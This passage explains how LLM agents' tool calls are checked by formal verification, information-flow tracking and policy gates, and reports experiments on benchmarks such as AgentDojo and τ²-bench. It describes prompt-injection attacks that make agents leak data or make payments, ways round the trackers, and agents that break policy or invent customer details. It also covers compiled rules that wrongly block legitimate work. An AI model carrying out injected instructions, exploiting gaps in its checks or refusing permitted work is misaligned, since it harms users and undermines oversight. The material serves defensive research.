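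The weak point is how the function gets its inputs. At run time, another language model reads the agent's text and fills in the amount and the other arguments. Suppose the agent is about to pay $38,000, but a misleading line in the invoice makes this second model report $3,800. The function then approves $3,800, as it was proved to do, and the agent pays $38,000. Taking the amount directly from the tool call would avoid this error. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a person has to check the conditions, because a language model wrote them.

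On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero, but so did a simpler defence that asked a language model whether each action complied. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof helped, although a proof is mainly useful for cases that a benchmark doesn't contain. On a second benchmark, about which users may do what on websites, two of the three versions tested missed 1% of the forbidden actions, even though the system is built around a verified function.

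### The software around the model

Information-flow control tracks where each value came from and restricts what it may influence. CaMeL applies this to agents by dividing the work between two language models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside documents, and plans the work. A quarantined model reads the documents but can't call tools. The plan takes the form of a program, which for an invoice might be:

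```
text    = read_invoice("A-17")
amount  = quarantined_model("find the amount", text)
account = quarantined_model("find the account number", text)
pay(amount, account)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the payroll file to an outsider. The program was complete before any model read the invoice, and it contains no call that sends email, so the instruction can't make it send one. Untrusted data may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity.

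An attacker could still change the account number, because the program pays whatever account the quarantined model returns. To defend against this, CaMeL's interpreter also records the origin of every value, and a policy on `pay` can refuse an account number that came from an untrusted document.

The guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents without data policies. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the database text as untrusted but included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treated every request as trusted. The messaging agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

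One remedy for the security gap between agents is to send instructions and data through separate channels. On the benchmark used to test it, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the remedy. The gap rarely mattered on this benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

CaMeL also has no proof that its tracking catches everything, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found cases that it misses. This is a shortened version of one:

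```
rich = True
if balance <= 10000: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it because of secret data. If the balance is above 10,000, the program skips the change, so `rich` keeps its public label, the email goes out, and the outsider learns something about the balance. The loop that restarts CaMeL after a failed attempt can also leak secrets. It is outside the tracked program, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. An attacker who can cause enough attempts can recover the whole secret.

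Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret". Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. Roughly, if the starting data of two runs differs only in its untrusted parts, each possible trusted result is equally likely in both. The theorem has to be about probabilities because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

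There is one exception, for runs that never produce a result, including runs that the language blocks. Write μ and ν for the probabilities of the trusted results in the two cases. The theorem implies that

distance(μ, ν) ≤ (chance of no result in case 1 + chance of no result in case 2) / 2

The distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two probabilities of each possible result. If both runs always finish, the distance is zero. If one fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the distance is at most 0.03.

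Lean has checked the proof, which covers every program in the language, including programs that the model writes during a run. The verified interpreter is also the software that calls the model, which removes the usual gap between the proved version and the running one. The theorem holds even if the model misbehaves, provided that developers label data sources correctly. How well a tool is protected depends on the checks that developers put in front of it. The experiments used simulated tools written in LLMbda, not connections to a real bank.

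Strict noninterference would make most invoices unpayable, because the amount and the account number come from a document the supplier wrote. LLMbda therefore has a command, `endorse`, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. The proof guarantees that endorsing a value can't leak secrets, but not that the value was trustworthy.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against instructions hidden in documents. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL with its policies switched on completed 18. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Removing `endorse` stopped that attack but also some legitimate work. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed runs fell from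 36 to 30. The attack figure somewhat overstates how well label tracking works, because about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations needed an action that the agent's plan would never contain.

Someone still has to decide when an account number from an invoice is reliable enough to use for a payment. Comparing it with the supplier's confirmed details can settle this, but knowing that it came from an outside source doesn't.

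### A gate over tool calls

A gate makes that comparison for each proposed call. Let s be the stored records and a a proposed call. Safe(s) means that every payment so far had an approval and that the month's total is within the limit. The proof has to show that

for all s and a: if Safe(s) holds and the gate allows a, then Safe(s after a) holds

If the records start out safe, Safe is an invariant. It holds whatever call the model proposes, because the formula covers every possible call. The proof is fairly easy because the gate only compares a few well-defined values, such as an amount and a yes-or-no approval.

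AWS designed Cedar, its language for access rules, with this kind of analysis in mind. The invoice policy might look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"invoices", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.approved && context.amount <= 5000
       && context.spent + context.amount <= 25000 };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a `forbid` rule that applies overrides every `permit`. The language has no loops, so every evaluation finishes, and a tool can translate the rules into constraints for an SMT solver. The company can then use the solver to check whether the rules could permit any request without approval, or whether a new version permits something the old version refused.

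The Cedar team has proved properties such as refusal by default and the priority of `forbid`, first in Dafny and later in Lean. These proofs cover how Cedar evaluates any set of rules. They don't establish that the company wrote the right rules, and using a language model to draft them can introduce more errors.

The proofs also don't cover the values in `context`. Cedar stores nothing between requests, so another program has to supply `approved` and `spent`, and that program is part of the trusted base. Suppose the company has spent $20,000 this month and two payments of $4,000 arrive at the same time. If both checks use the old total, both pass, and spending reaches $28,000. The formula above holds only if the system records one payment before it checks the next.

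*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) argues that a checker should refuse an action when it cannot determine whether the action is safe. Meijer thinks wrongly allowing an action is worse than wrongly refusing one, because an unsafe action can do great harm, while a refused agent can propose something else. Courts, by contrast, presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

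One proposal is to have the agent write its whole plan in a simple logical language before it acts. For example, a customer persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1. The dealer's rules would define which combinations of car and price are permitted, and the plan would define the deals the agent might make. A checker uses an SMT solver to search for a deal that the plan allows but the rules don't. The $1 sale is such a deal if the rules include a minimum price, so the checker rejects the plan and the agent writes another. For properties that are harder to verify, the model can supply a proof along with its plan. A simple proof checker rejects any false proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

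This is also a practical way to work within the limits of Rice's theorem, because the checker never has to classify every plan correctly. Meijer claims that writing another plan costs nothing, and the VeriGuard experiments give this claim some support. Under attack, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.1% of its tasks when the system only blocked forbidden actions. It completed 63.3% when the system halted the forbidden tool call, explained the violation and asked for a new plan. This was about the same share as with no attack and no defence.

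But repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to find a gap in the rules. If the gate blocks a $12,000 payment for an approved invoice, the agent may discover that three payments of $4,000 each pass.

A more general objection is that a gate proves only that an action is permitted, and a permitted action can still be a bad decision. A chatbot that sold every car at the minimum price would pass all of Meijer's checks and could put the dealer out of business. An invoice agent with enough money for six of ten approved invoices could pay for stationery and leave the electricity bill unpaid.

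This is true, but the gate still limits the harm bad judgement can do. However badly the invoice agent chooses, it can't spend more than $25,000 a month or pay an invoice that nobody approved. Some judgements can also be turned into rules. For example, the dealer could cap the average discount each week. These limits aren't enough when the worst outcome they permit is intolerable, as it can be when an agent may deny health claims on grounds of carelessness, so a person should make those decisions.

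### Matching the proof to the failure

Dantas and colleagues found no approach that catches every violation, raises no false alarms, scales to large problems, captures what the rules mean and leaves the agent useful. A company therefore has to choose, and the easiest way is to start with a failure it worries about, then look for the part of the system where someone can state an exact rule against that failure.

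| Failure | What to verify | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice that no manager approved | Gate | The rule needs only the proposed call and the approval record |
| Text in an invoice makes the agent email the payroll file to an outsider | Information flow | The origin of the instruction and of the data matters more than the form of the call |
| A rarely used branch skips the review step or never finishes | Workflow graph | A search can cover every branch before launch |
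| A small network that controls a pump reverses its advice after a tiny change in pressure | Neural network | The inputs are a few numbers with known ranges |
| The agent pays for stationery before electricity | None of them | No exact rule exists, so the company has to test the agent or ask a person |

For most agents that act through tools, the gate should be verified first. Its proof is small, applies to agents that choose their own steps, and still holds when the vendor replaces the model.

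Information-flow tracking is worth adding when an agent both reads documents from outsiders and can send data out. A gate that checks only the recipient and the message can't reliably detect whether the message contains payroll data. However, developers have to rebuild the agent around the tracking and decide which untrusted values to treat as trusted.

A workflow check is fast enough to run whenever a graph of the workflow exists. Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. But it can't replace the gate, because a model that reaches the payment step in the right order can still enter the wrong amount. Proofs about the neural network itself suit small numerical controllers, including some in power systems, but not the language model that reads the invoices.

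Some decisions need two of these mechanisms. When an email asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details, information-flow tracking can keep the new account number marked as untrusted, and a gate can block the change until an employee has logged a phone call confirming it. The proofs for both mechanisms assume that the employee called the number already on file, not the one in the email.

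## Writing down what correct behaviour means

A gate that provably enforces its rules can still enforce the wrong ones, so it is important to translate the company's policy accurately into a specification.

### Four meanings of "correct"

Suppose the invoice agent pays $3,800 to the cloud supplier. Someone who calls the payment correct may mean that the company's rules permitted it, that the manager wanted it, that the facts behind it were true, or that it turned out well. In each row of this table, only one of these four conditions fails.

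| What happened | Permitted | Intended | True facts | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager wanted the invoice paid but forgot to record her approval | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She approved it and asked for payment on Friday; the agent paid on Monday and earned an early-payment discount | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent paid because the records listed the invoice as overdue; it wasn't, but the manager wanted it paid anyway | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
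| Everything was in order, but the supplier went bankrupt the next day and the prepaid service stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A proof about the gate covers only the "Permitted" column. The gate reads its facts from records, so the accuracy of those records is part of the trusted base. The company can turn part of the manager's intent into rules by having her record a payment date and an account number along with her approval, but she won't think of everything, and a check on Monday can't detect a bankruptcy that happens on Tuesday.

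The first row also shows a cost. A gate would refuse that payment, even though the manager wants it and the company would benefit.

### What makes policies hard to translate

Some words have no exact test. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. A programmer can leave such a word for a person to judge or replace it with a condition that software can check, but that condition may forbid too much. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's reasoning and tool calls as it works. A language model writes the checks from a policy. One safety benchmark included a warning against calling tools before having "the necessary information". The checks written from such warnings were overly cautious, and the agents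 became less helpful on tasks they could have done safely.

Exceptions can have exceptions. An insurance contract might cover water damage, exclude floods, but still cover floods from a burst water main. A translator who leaves out that last exception produces a gate that rejects valid claims.

Clauses can also conflict. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band download "any track" but forbids everyone to download a track that is under embargo. Taken literally, the two sentences contradict each other. Most people would treat the embargo as a limit on the band's right, and Cedar, the language for access rules, gives the same result because its `forbid` rules take priority. In another policy, however, the same default could silently settle a conflict the policy's owner had never noticed.

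Omissions are harder to spot, since there is no text to translate. For example, a policy might list three people who may approve invoices without saying whether anyone else can. A colleague would probably ask, but a program must be given the answer in advance. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common problem.

Agents also have to follow rules that depend on what people say to them. τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, includes an airline whose agent must list the details of a booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) scored the same recorded conversations under two readings of this rule. When every change needed its own confirmation, 66.3% of the changes made by an agent without a gate broke the policy. When one confirmation could cover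 several changes, 36.8% did. The researchers did not score whether the agent had listed the details, because they saw no way for a program to test that.

### Law as code

People have been translating legal rules into programs for decades. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote much of a 1981 statute in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Parts of the Act suit this treatment well. Leaving out some dates, one rule is

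```
citizen(child) if born_in_uk(child)
               and some parent is a citizen or settled in the UK
```

Other parts don't. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom meets these conditions unless someone shows otherwise. The program can therefore conclude that a child is a citizen and later have to withdraw that conclusion when new evidence about the parents turns up. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion. For an invoice agent, a rule such as "treat an invoice as undisputed unless someone has complained" raises the same difficulty, because the complaint may arrive after the payment. The Act also requires some applicants to be "of good character", which no program could decide, so a person had to supply the answer.

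Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, lets a programmer write a general rule and attach exceptions to it, much as a statute does. If two exceptions apply and nothing determines which has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing. The code for each article sits next to its legal text, so a lawyer and a programmer can read them together. When the designers translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the official software.

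That kind of work takes experts a long time, so people now want language models to do it.

### How well language models translate

A translation can be well formed and still be wrong. Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, tests how well models translate planning problems, such as rearranging a stack of blocks, from English into PDDL, a formal language for starting positions and goals. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, wrote well-formed PDDL 96.1% of the time but described the right problem only 24.8% of the time. A syntax checker would have accepted about 95% of its wrong answers. Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the whole field's bottleneck, report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL on one benchmark were correct.

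Those figures are history, and newer models do much better, especially with a solver's help. AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, has a model translate one requirement at a time into a small condition in Cedar. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, sees a plain-English version of each condition next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it. AutoCedar then combines the approved conditions into two kinds of bound. A floor contains requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling contains everything that it may allow. For each type of request, the solver has to show that

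floors ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceilings

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. A model writes the complete policy, and the solver checks both relations for every possible request. If one fails, the solver returns an example of a request that breaks it. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the album policy by hand, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar passes such examples back to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, and the bounds stay fixed while the model tries again.

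The researchers tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 89.0% of cases. The same model achieved 66.0% when it wrote the policy directly. These requirements were probably clearer than most company policies, because a language model had written them from exact specifications.

The difference was larger on 316 requests from three sets of existing requirements, in healthcare, education and conference management. Here each method also had to define its own vocabulary of users, actions and attributes. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253, and the policies decided 109 of those correctly.

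AutoCedar did best when it didn't have to interpret the requirements. On a separate set of 221 tasks with the bounds already written, it found a policy within them every time, at an average cost of less than five cents. Current models seem able to satisfy a precise specification fairly reliably, so most of the remaining errors probably come from writing the specification.

Automatic translation can also cover rules that nobody has had time to code by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes work on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. An earlier team had hand-coded 23 of the rules. One model translated the policy into Cedar, Cedar's own tools checked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and another model judged whether the translation matched the English. Mondl and colleagues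 also added some constraints from the earlier team's software.

They then replayed recorded runs through the new rules without letting the agent respond. The new rules would have blocked something in 167 of the 300 runs that never broke the 23 hand-coded rules.

That shows wider coverage, but not that the rules are right. In 86 of those runs the agent tried to change a record, and the new rules blocked the change in 85, but a gate that refused every change would have blocked all 86. The researchers didn't measure how much useful work the agent could still do.

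### When the proof is right and the rule is wrong

A proof against a wrong specification gives false assurance, because people may look no further once something is called "proved". For example, AutoCedar returned a policy for 197 of the 200 requirements. All 197 policies had passed every check against their bounds, but 19 of them differed from the correct policy.

The error can be in the vocabulary, before anyone writes a rule. Suppose the vocabulary for the album policy gives each user a role, such as "band member", but doesn't record which band. The policy then lets a member of any band download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this, because the bounds use the same vocabulary. Someone has to notice the omission when reviewing the vocabulary.

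Having a model write the proof doesn't help with this problem. In one version of interwhen, a language model writes a specification of the policy in Lean, then a program that checks the agent's actions, and then a proof that the program matches the specification. Lean checks the proof. But if the model misreads "$25,000 a month" as a limit for each supplier, it can write the misreading into the specification, build a program that enforces it and prove that the two agree. Bhat and colleagues accept that a person still has to compare the specification with the English policy, though this is much less work than reviewing all of the code.

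Even a faithful translation can fail if the policy is incomplete. Bhat and colleagues read a few recorded runs and found that the telecom policy in τ²-bench allowed an agent to top up a customer's data by "at most 2GB", while the benchmark's tasks required exactly 2GB. Checks taken from the written policy alone raised the agent's success rate from 32% to 42%, and adding rules learned from recorded runs raised it to 71%. Some of that gain may be specific to this benchmark, but it suggests that the written policy left out much of the information the agent needed.

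One way to catch a misreading is to translate the policy twice and compare the results. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this to build test tasks for agents. A model turns a passage from a manual into a list of checks on the agent's trace. Separately, it turns the same passage into a world model, which describes what each action requires and changes. An SMT solver then searches for a trace on which the two disagree.

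Suppose a manual lets staff order a monitor only when the warehouse has none. If the checks omit this condition and the world model includes it, the solver can return a trace in which the agent orders a monitor that was in stock. The model that wrote both then decides which one to repair, and a person can review any conflict it fails to resolve.

The final set contains 285 of the 703 tasks generated this way. The researchers did not review the unresolved disagreements, so some of the discarded tasks may have been fine. They inspected the accepted tasks and found none in which both versions contained the same mistake. Still, GPT-5.4 wrote both versions and could have misread the manual the same way twice. The solver also checked only traces of up to 16 tool calls.

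### NOMOS: from a written policy to a gate

Yu and colleagues at the company Corners wanted to know what goes wrong when a gate enforces a model's translation exactly as written. Their compiler, NOMOS, turns a policy into a gate in four passes.

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to match each clause with a condition and the tools it applies to. It runs five times, so that a majority vote can later discard rules that appear only occasionally.
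3. RESOLVE compares each proposed rule with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or rejects it if it can't work.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Only EXTRACT uses a language model, and it must choose from a fixed list of conditions. People prepare that list in advance, along with tables that show which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition uses. The finished gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's claim that "the customer has agreed" has no effect on the gate's decision.

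The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. EXTRACT turned this into a rule that nobody could ever satisfy:

```
extracted: block every tool until the customer is authenticated
problem:   find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip
           are the tools that authenticate her
repair:    let those two tools run first
```

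With the original rule, the agent couldn't have done anything in any retail conversation. RESOLVE finds this fault by looking up which tools can satisfy the condition, and fixes it by removing them from the list of tools the rule blocks. It needs no solver, because it only compares lists of names.

RESOLVE found that 36.7% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13.2% of those for the retailer had a structural defect.

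| Defect in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| It reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy its condition | 5 | 0 |
| It demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| It blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The vote also merged duplicates, leaving 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. When the researchers switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication, but the airline had no tool for that, so the rule would have blocked all 14 tools.

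RESOLVE checks one rule at a time, so it misses pairs of rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. It also doesn't detect when a working rule has the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

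To find such errors, the researchers replayed the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate, using only conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful. They flagged any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a particular tool. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to reactivating phone lines, where it would have refused none of 44 calls, so it needed repair only for payment requests.

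With the finished gate in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. A separate set of handwritten rules scored the changes, and every change needed its own confirmation.

Part of the airline improvement came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. But it also completed more tasks properly, and the safe success rate rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. For the retailer, the rate rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but nearly all of that gain disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

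Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 broke two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. The airline gate also refused some legitimate requests. The policy bans changes to basic economy flights but lets those customers upgrade their cabin, and the compiled rule blocked the upgrades too. Comparing the compiled rule with the handwritten ones couldn't reveal the error, because the person who wrote those had made the same mistake. The researchers found it when they had another model judge a sample of refusals against the full policy. That model was unreliable in other cases, so they checked its objections against the records.

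Corners has published the rules and the scoring but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders can check only part of this work.

### Payments that the banking rules let through

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in documents. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote one page of ordinary banking rules. NOMOS turned it into three:

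- Pay only recipients whom the account holder named or who appear in the transaction history.
- Accept a new password only from the account holder.
- Make no change that the account holder didn't ask for.

The attack succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the gate. With the gate, no attack succeeded, although the agent tried to carry out the attacker's instructions in 122 runs. Three rules were enough to stop nine kinds of attack because most of the attacks needed a payment to an unknown account. An attacker could reword the request, split the amount or hide stolen data in the payment's description, but the recipient would still be unknown.

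However, in 8 of the 288 runs the agent made a payment the attacker had requested but sent it to someone else, who was already in the transaction history. These payments totalled $710. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Of that, $40,000 was sent in four payments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The benchmark counted none of these runs as successful attacks, because the money didn't reach the attacker.

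The policy's clause on recipients allowed all of these payments. Its clause on unrequested changes should have stopped them, but the program that checks this clause treats any payment to a known recipient as requested. The gate therefore permitted payments the user didn't intend, which is the case in the second row of the table at the start of this section. Yu and colleagues say that a stricter rule would have to link each payment to a request for it, but they haven't tested such a rule.

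A list of known recipients is also only as reliable as the history it is built from. If anyone who sends the user money becomes a known recipient, an attacker could get on the list by first sending a small sum. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the experiment didn't test this.

Recipient rules can also block legitimate work, much more often in office messaging than in payments. One user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill, and the gate blocked the payment. Across the banking tasks without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. On AgentDojo's office-messaging tasks, a similar rule reduced the share completed from 90.5% to 14.3%, because those tasks often require the agent to act on names and links it finds in messages.

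### Checking a specification before using it

The errors above suggest five checks, most of which a program can do. The example is again the invoice policy, with its limits of $5,000 per invoice and $25,000 a month.

The first step is to check coverage by numbering every clause and noting next to each one the rule that enforces it, the person who decides it, or the reason it needs neither. A person would decide a clause such as "pay only for satisfactory work". This step is tedious but necessary, because a gate gives no warning when it lacks a clause. NOMOS proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy.

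A solver should then check reachability by searching for a trace that ends in a permitted payment. If none exists, the rules make the agent's job impossible. Searching whole traces also finds pairs of rules that block each other, which NOMOS can miss. A rule might also never refuse anything, so the solver should find at least one call that each rule blocks. AutoCedar similarly requires every condition to allow some requests but not all.

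Contradictions often appear when different people add clauses. Suppose the finance department requires two approvals for any invoice over $4,000, and the IT department lets only its director approve cloud services. A $4,500 invoice for cloud services then needs two approvals, but only one person can give them. When AutoCedar finds conditions that can't all hold, it removes them one at a time until it has the smallest set that still conflicts. The policy's owner can then reconcile the two clauses without searching the whole document.

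The fourth check needs the policy's owner herself. She may not read logic, but she can judge an example. Suppose two translators disagree about whether an approval covers an invoice or only the exact amount on it:

```
A allows: the invoice has an approval, and amount ≤ 5000
B allows: the invoice has an approval for this amount, and amount ≤ 5000
A allows and B refuses?   yes: approved for 3800, amount = 4900
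```

Someone can now ask her, "A manager approved $3,800, the supplier raised the bill to $4,900, and the agent paid it. Is that all right?" If she says no, B is the better rule. The second translation can come from a person or a different model, which is less likely to share the first one's mistakes. Even where the translations agree, she should see a few borderline cases, such as an invoice for exactly $5,000 or a refund that brings the month's total back under the limit.

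Finally, the company should replay the rules over past work. If the gate would have refused payments that the company was happy with, or allowed some that it later regretted, someone should find out why. The 90% threshold that Yu and colleagues used catches rules that refuse almost everything, but it wouldn't catch one that wrongly refuses one payment in ten, so a person should also read a sample of the refusals. Replay can't test situations that never arose. In the airline data, no successful conversation included a call to the tool that issues travel certificates, so replay couldn't test the confirmation rule for that tool.

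When a policy changes, the links from the coverage step show which rules the change affects. If someone corrects a requirement in AutoCedar, the system withdraws approval only from the conditions that the correction concerns. It then recalculates the bounds and checks the whole new policy against them, because a change to one clause can create a conflict with another.

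## Checking plans and actions while the agent works

A gate has to check each tool call against the company's specification while the agent works, because the tools usually don't. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in customer-service benchmarks carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. For example, an airline's agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket without getting an error message.

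### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay $3,800 for invoice A-17.

1. The gate intercepts the call. The agent must have no other route to the bank.
2. The gate gathers the facts that the rule mentions: the approval for A-17, the supplier's confirmed account and the month's total.
3. It evaluates the rule on those facts, the proposed call and the trace so far.
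4. It allows the call, refuses it, substitutes a permitted call such as `request_approval`, or escalates to a person.

If the call runs, the gate records the result before it checks another one.

The facts in step 2 have to come from records that the agent can't write to. In one test of Agent-C, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for her refund to go to PayPal. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the PayPal refund even though its instructions included this policy. Agent-C compares the proposed payment method with the order record, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that with this check the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

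Some facts, such as what a customer wants and agrees to, exist only in the conversation. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sensibly lets the customer's messages establish these facts, but requires a tool result to establish that she is eligible for what she wants.

### Four ways to evaluate the rule

The simplest way is a rule monitor. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language in which each rule has three parts:

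```
trigger:    the agent calls pay
predicate:  amount > 5000
enforce:    ask the user to confirm
```

Rules of this kind are easy to read, but many policies also depend on the order of events. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write temporal rules over the whole trace. Before each call runs, their program adds it to the trace and checks whether any rule is now definitely broken. The program can enforce "search before answering" this way, but it has to leave rules such as "close every file you open" for a final check when the run ends.

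One study tested two responses to rule violations on seven models, using artificial tasks with arithmetic tools. The score was the weighted share of rules that the agent followed. When the checking program blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it, the score rose for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. When the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule, three models scored lower than they did without the program. Warnings seem to help agents correct themselves, but a payment gate can't let a forbidden call through on the second attempt.

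A third approach is to call an SMT solver for each action. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates the policy into constraints and checks them when the agent proposes a call. When the gate has the complete call and all the facts, it can compute whether the rule holds without a solver, as *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does at run time.

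A solver is more useful while part of the call is still unknown. Agent-C combines a solver with constrained generation, so it intervenes while the model is writing the call. It checks whether any way of finishing the half-written call would satisfy the rules. If the company has already spent its $25,000 for the month, no positive amount would satisfy them, so the system could stop the model at the word `pay`. When Agent-C rejects a choice, it goes back, penalizes that choice and has the model choose different text. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C waits for the complete call and asks the model to try again if it breaks the rules.

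The tests of Agent-C included the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. These results are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with times averaged over retail and airline tasks.

| | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

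The agent took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no guard, and 23% longer with AgentSpec. It completed 38.7% of the airline tasks within the policy with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. Agent-C's developers ran this comparison, so a test by AgentSpec's developers might show better results for AgentSpec.

The smaller Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the retail tasks when Agent-C constrained its generation, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C waited for the complete call. Constrained generation also used 40% less output text.

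### The verifier tax

Stopping a bad call helps the customer only if the agent then finds a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,970 runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, using two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model either worked alone or had its proposed calls checked by the same model under a different prompt. One version of the checker also had the policy's safety rules in its prompt.

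GPT-OSS-20B with the policy-aware checker reached the goal in 21.5% of retail runs, but its safe success rate, which counts only successful runs without a violation, was 0.6%. The highest safe success rate across all twelve combinations of model, design and domain was 5.3%. Yet the checker stopped up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. With checking, the models processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

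The agent's most common violation was making up identifying details that it should have obtained from the customer or the records. Sah and colleagues conclude that the checker can detect violations, but the agent can't find a permitted alternative.

That is probably only part of the explanation. About 97% of the successful retail runs with the policy-aware checker contained a violation. If the checker had caught each attempted violation independently with probability 0.941, the number of attempts n needed for one to slip through that often would be given by

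1 − 0.941ⁿ = 0.97, so n ≈ 58

The average run had only 26 model calls, including the checker's. The checker and the script that scored the runs probably used different definitions of a violation, and the checker probably passed many calls that the script later marked as unsafe. Refusals also made less difference to overall success than the conclusion suggests. Agents reached the goal in 18.7% of runs with a refusal and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither.

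A better checker can apparently help a small model much more. Agent-C raised the share of τ-bench retail tasks that Qwen3-8B completed within the policy from 11.3% to 42.1%. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because each team wrote its own rules and the verifier-tax study used a much weaker model to play the customer. Nobody appears to have replicated that study, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better. But it does show that an agent can complete almost no tasks safely even when the interception rate is high.

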